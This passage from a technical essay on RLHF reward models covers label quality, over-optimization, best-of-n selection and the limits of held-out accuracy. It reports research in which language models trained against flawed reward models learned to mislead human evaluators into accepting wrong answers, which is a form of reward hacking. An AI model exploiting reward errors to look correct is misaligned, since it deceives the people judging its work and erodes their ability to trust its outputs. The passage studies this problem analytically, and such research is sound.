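A weaker penalty makes a wrong ranking much more harmful. With λ at 0.1, the first row rises from 63% to 93%, although the reward model still predicts a vote of only 56.5%. Picking the highest-scoring of several candidates ignores the size of the gap between scores. Suppose the language model writes the fluent, faulty reply 10% of the time and the plain one otherwise. A developer who generates 16 replies and keeps the one with the highest score will end up with the faulty reply 81% of the time.

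In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) observed this kind of effect with human evaluators. They trained a small language model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, using a reward model built from Chatbot Arena votes. Evaluators had three minutes per question and approved of the model's answers 9.4 percentage points more often after training, but the answers were hardly more correct. On questions the model got wrong both before and after training, evaluators accepted the wrong answer 47% of the time before and 70% after.

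A second reward model in the same study learned from people who had judged answers without a time limit. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted still rose, from 41% to 65%. The language models were small and are now old, but the result shows a risk in relying on slow, careful labels. A reward model trained on them can still make errors, and optimization will then produce replies that exploit those errors.

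*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) traced the process using a large reward model in place of people. As a language model drifted further from its starting point, its true score first rose and then fell, even though the score it was training on kept improving. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, add the number of labels to the picture. They find that the achievable gain grows roughly with

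√(the smaller of log M and K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is how far the language model may drift from its starting point. A developer should therefore let K grow only as fast as the logarithm of M. When labels are the limiting factor, going from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons raises the gain by only about 12%.

This rule protects against having too few labels, but not against labels that are wrong in the same direction. More data brings the reward model closer to the truth in these experiments because the better reply is always the more likely choice. If quick labels favor a fluent but worse reply, adding more of them would reinforce the error. Aouad and colleagues mention ensembles as one remedy for over-optimization. A developer trains several reward models and might use only their lowest score. But if all the models learned from quick labels, they would probably all rank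 the fluent reply first.

### What held-out accuracy cannot settle

A reward model's accuracy on held-out labels depends on how the developer collected those labels. Suppose 5% of pairs resemble the fluent and plain replies, and two reward models differ only on those pairs. One ranks the fluent reply first and the other the plain reply.

| Labels in the test set | Fluent first | Plain first | Difference over all pairs |
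|---|---|---|---|
| 90% quick | 56.5% | 43.5% | Fluent ahead by 0.65 points |
| Half quick | 42.5% | 57.5% | Plain ahead by 0.75 points |
| All slow | 25% | 75% | Plain ahead by 2.5 points |

The middle columns show accuracy on the disputed pairs. A test set with the same mixture of labels as the training data will favor the reward model that fits that mixture, whatever it is. The developer therefore chooses the target when she chooses the test labels, and accuracy doesn't measure whether she chose well. P* is even harder to evaluate this way, because a reward model that abstains on disputed pairs has no accuracy on them. Filtering the labels changes the test too, just as dropping inconsistent raters changed some of the majority labels in Ghafouri and colleagues' harm data.

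In *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), three annotators judged which of two replies was more engaging, and the researchers trained and tested reward models on different selections of these labels. When the test set contained one randomly chosen label per pair, trained models looked hardly better than untrained ones. The researchers concluded that they needed pairs with unanimous labels to measure improvement, but found that single, sometimes conflicting labels could still train a reward model effectively. Unanimous labels show more clearly what annotators find engaging, but all three annotators can agree on which reply is more engaging without noticing an error.

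Once a developer has chosen the target, accuracy is more useful. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that accuracy on its benchmark strongly predicted how well a reward model picked the best of several replies. Results in reinforcement learning also depended on whether the reward model and the language model came from the same family.

Accuracy also doesn't measure the size of the gaps between scores. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a reward model can rank every pair correctly and still train a language model extremely slowly if it gives nearly equal scores to the replies the language model is likely to write. The paper's lower bound on training time rises as the variance of those scores falls, in proportion to the variance to the power −1/3. If inattention shrinks every gap to a tenth of its size, the variance falls to a hundredth and the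 bound rises by a factor of about 4.6. Developers usually rescale rewards, which would reverse the shrinkage if it were uniform, but rescaling cannot restore gaps that shrank only where the differences were hidden.

Besides measuring accuracy, a developer could plant known errors in fluent replies and check whether the reward model lowers their scores. This test would expose the fault in a reward model trained mostly on quick labels. But a developer who wanted to predict quick choices would have no reason to count the result as a failure.
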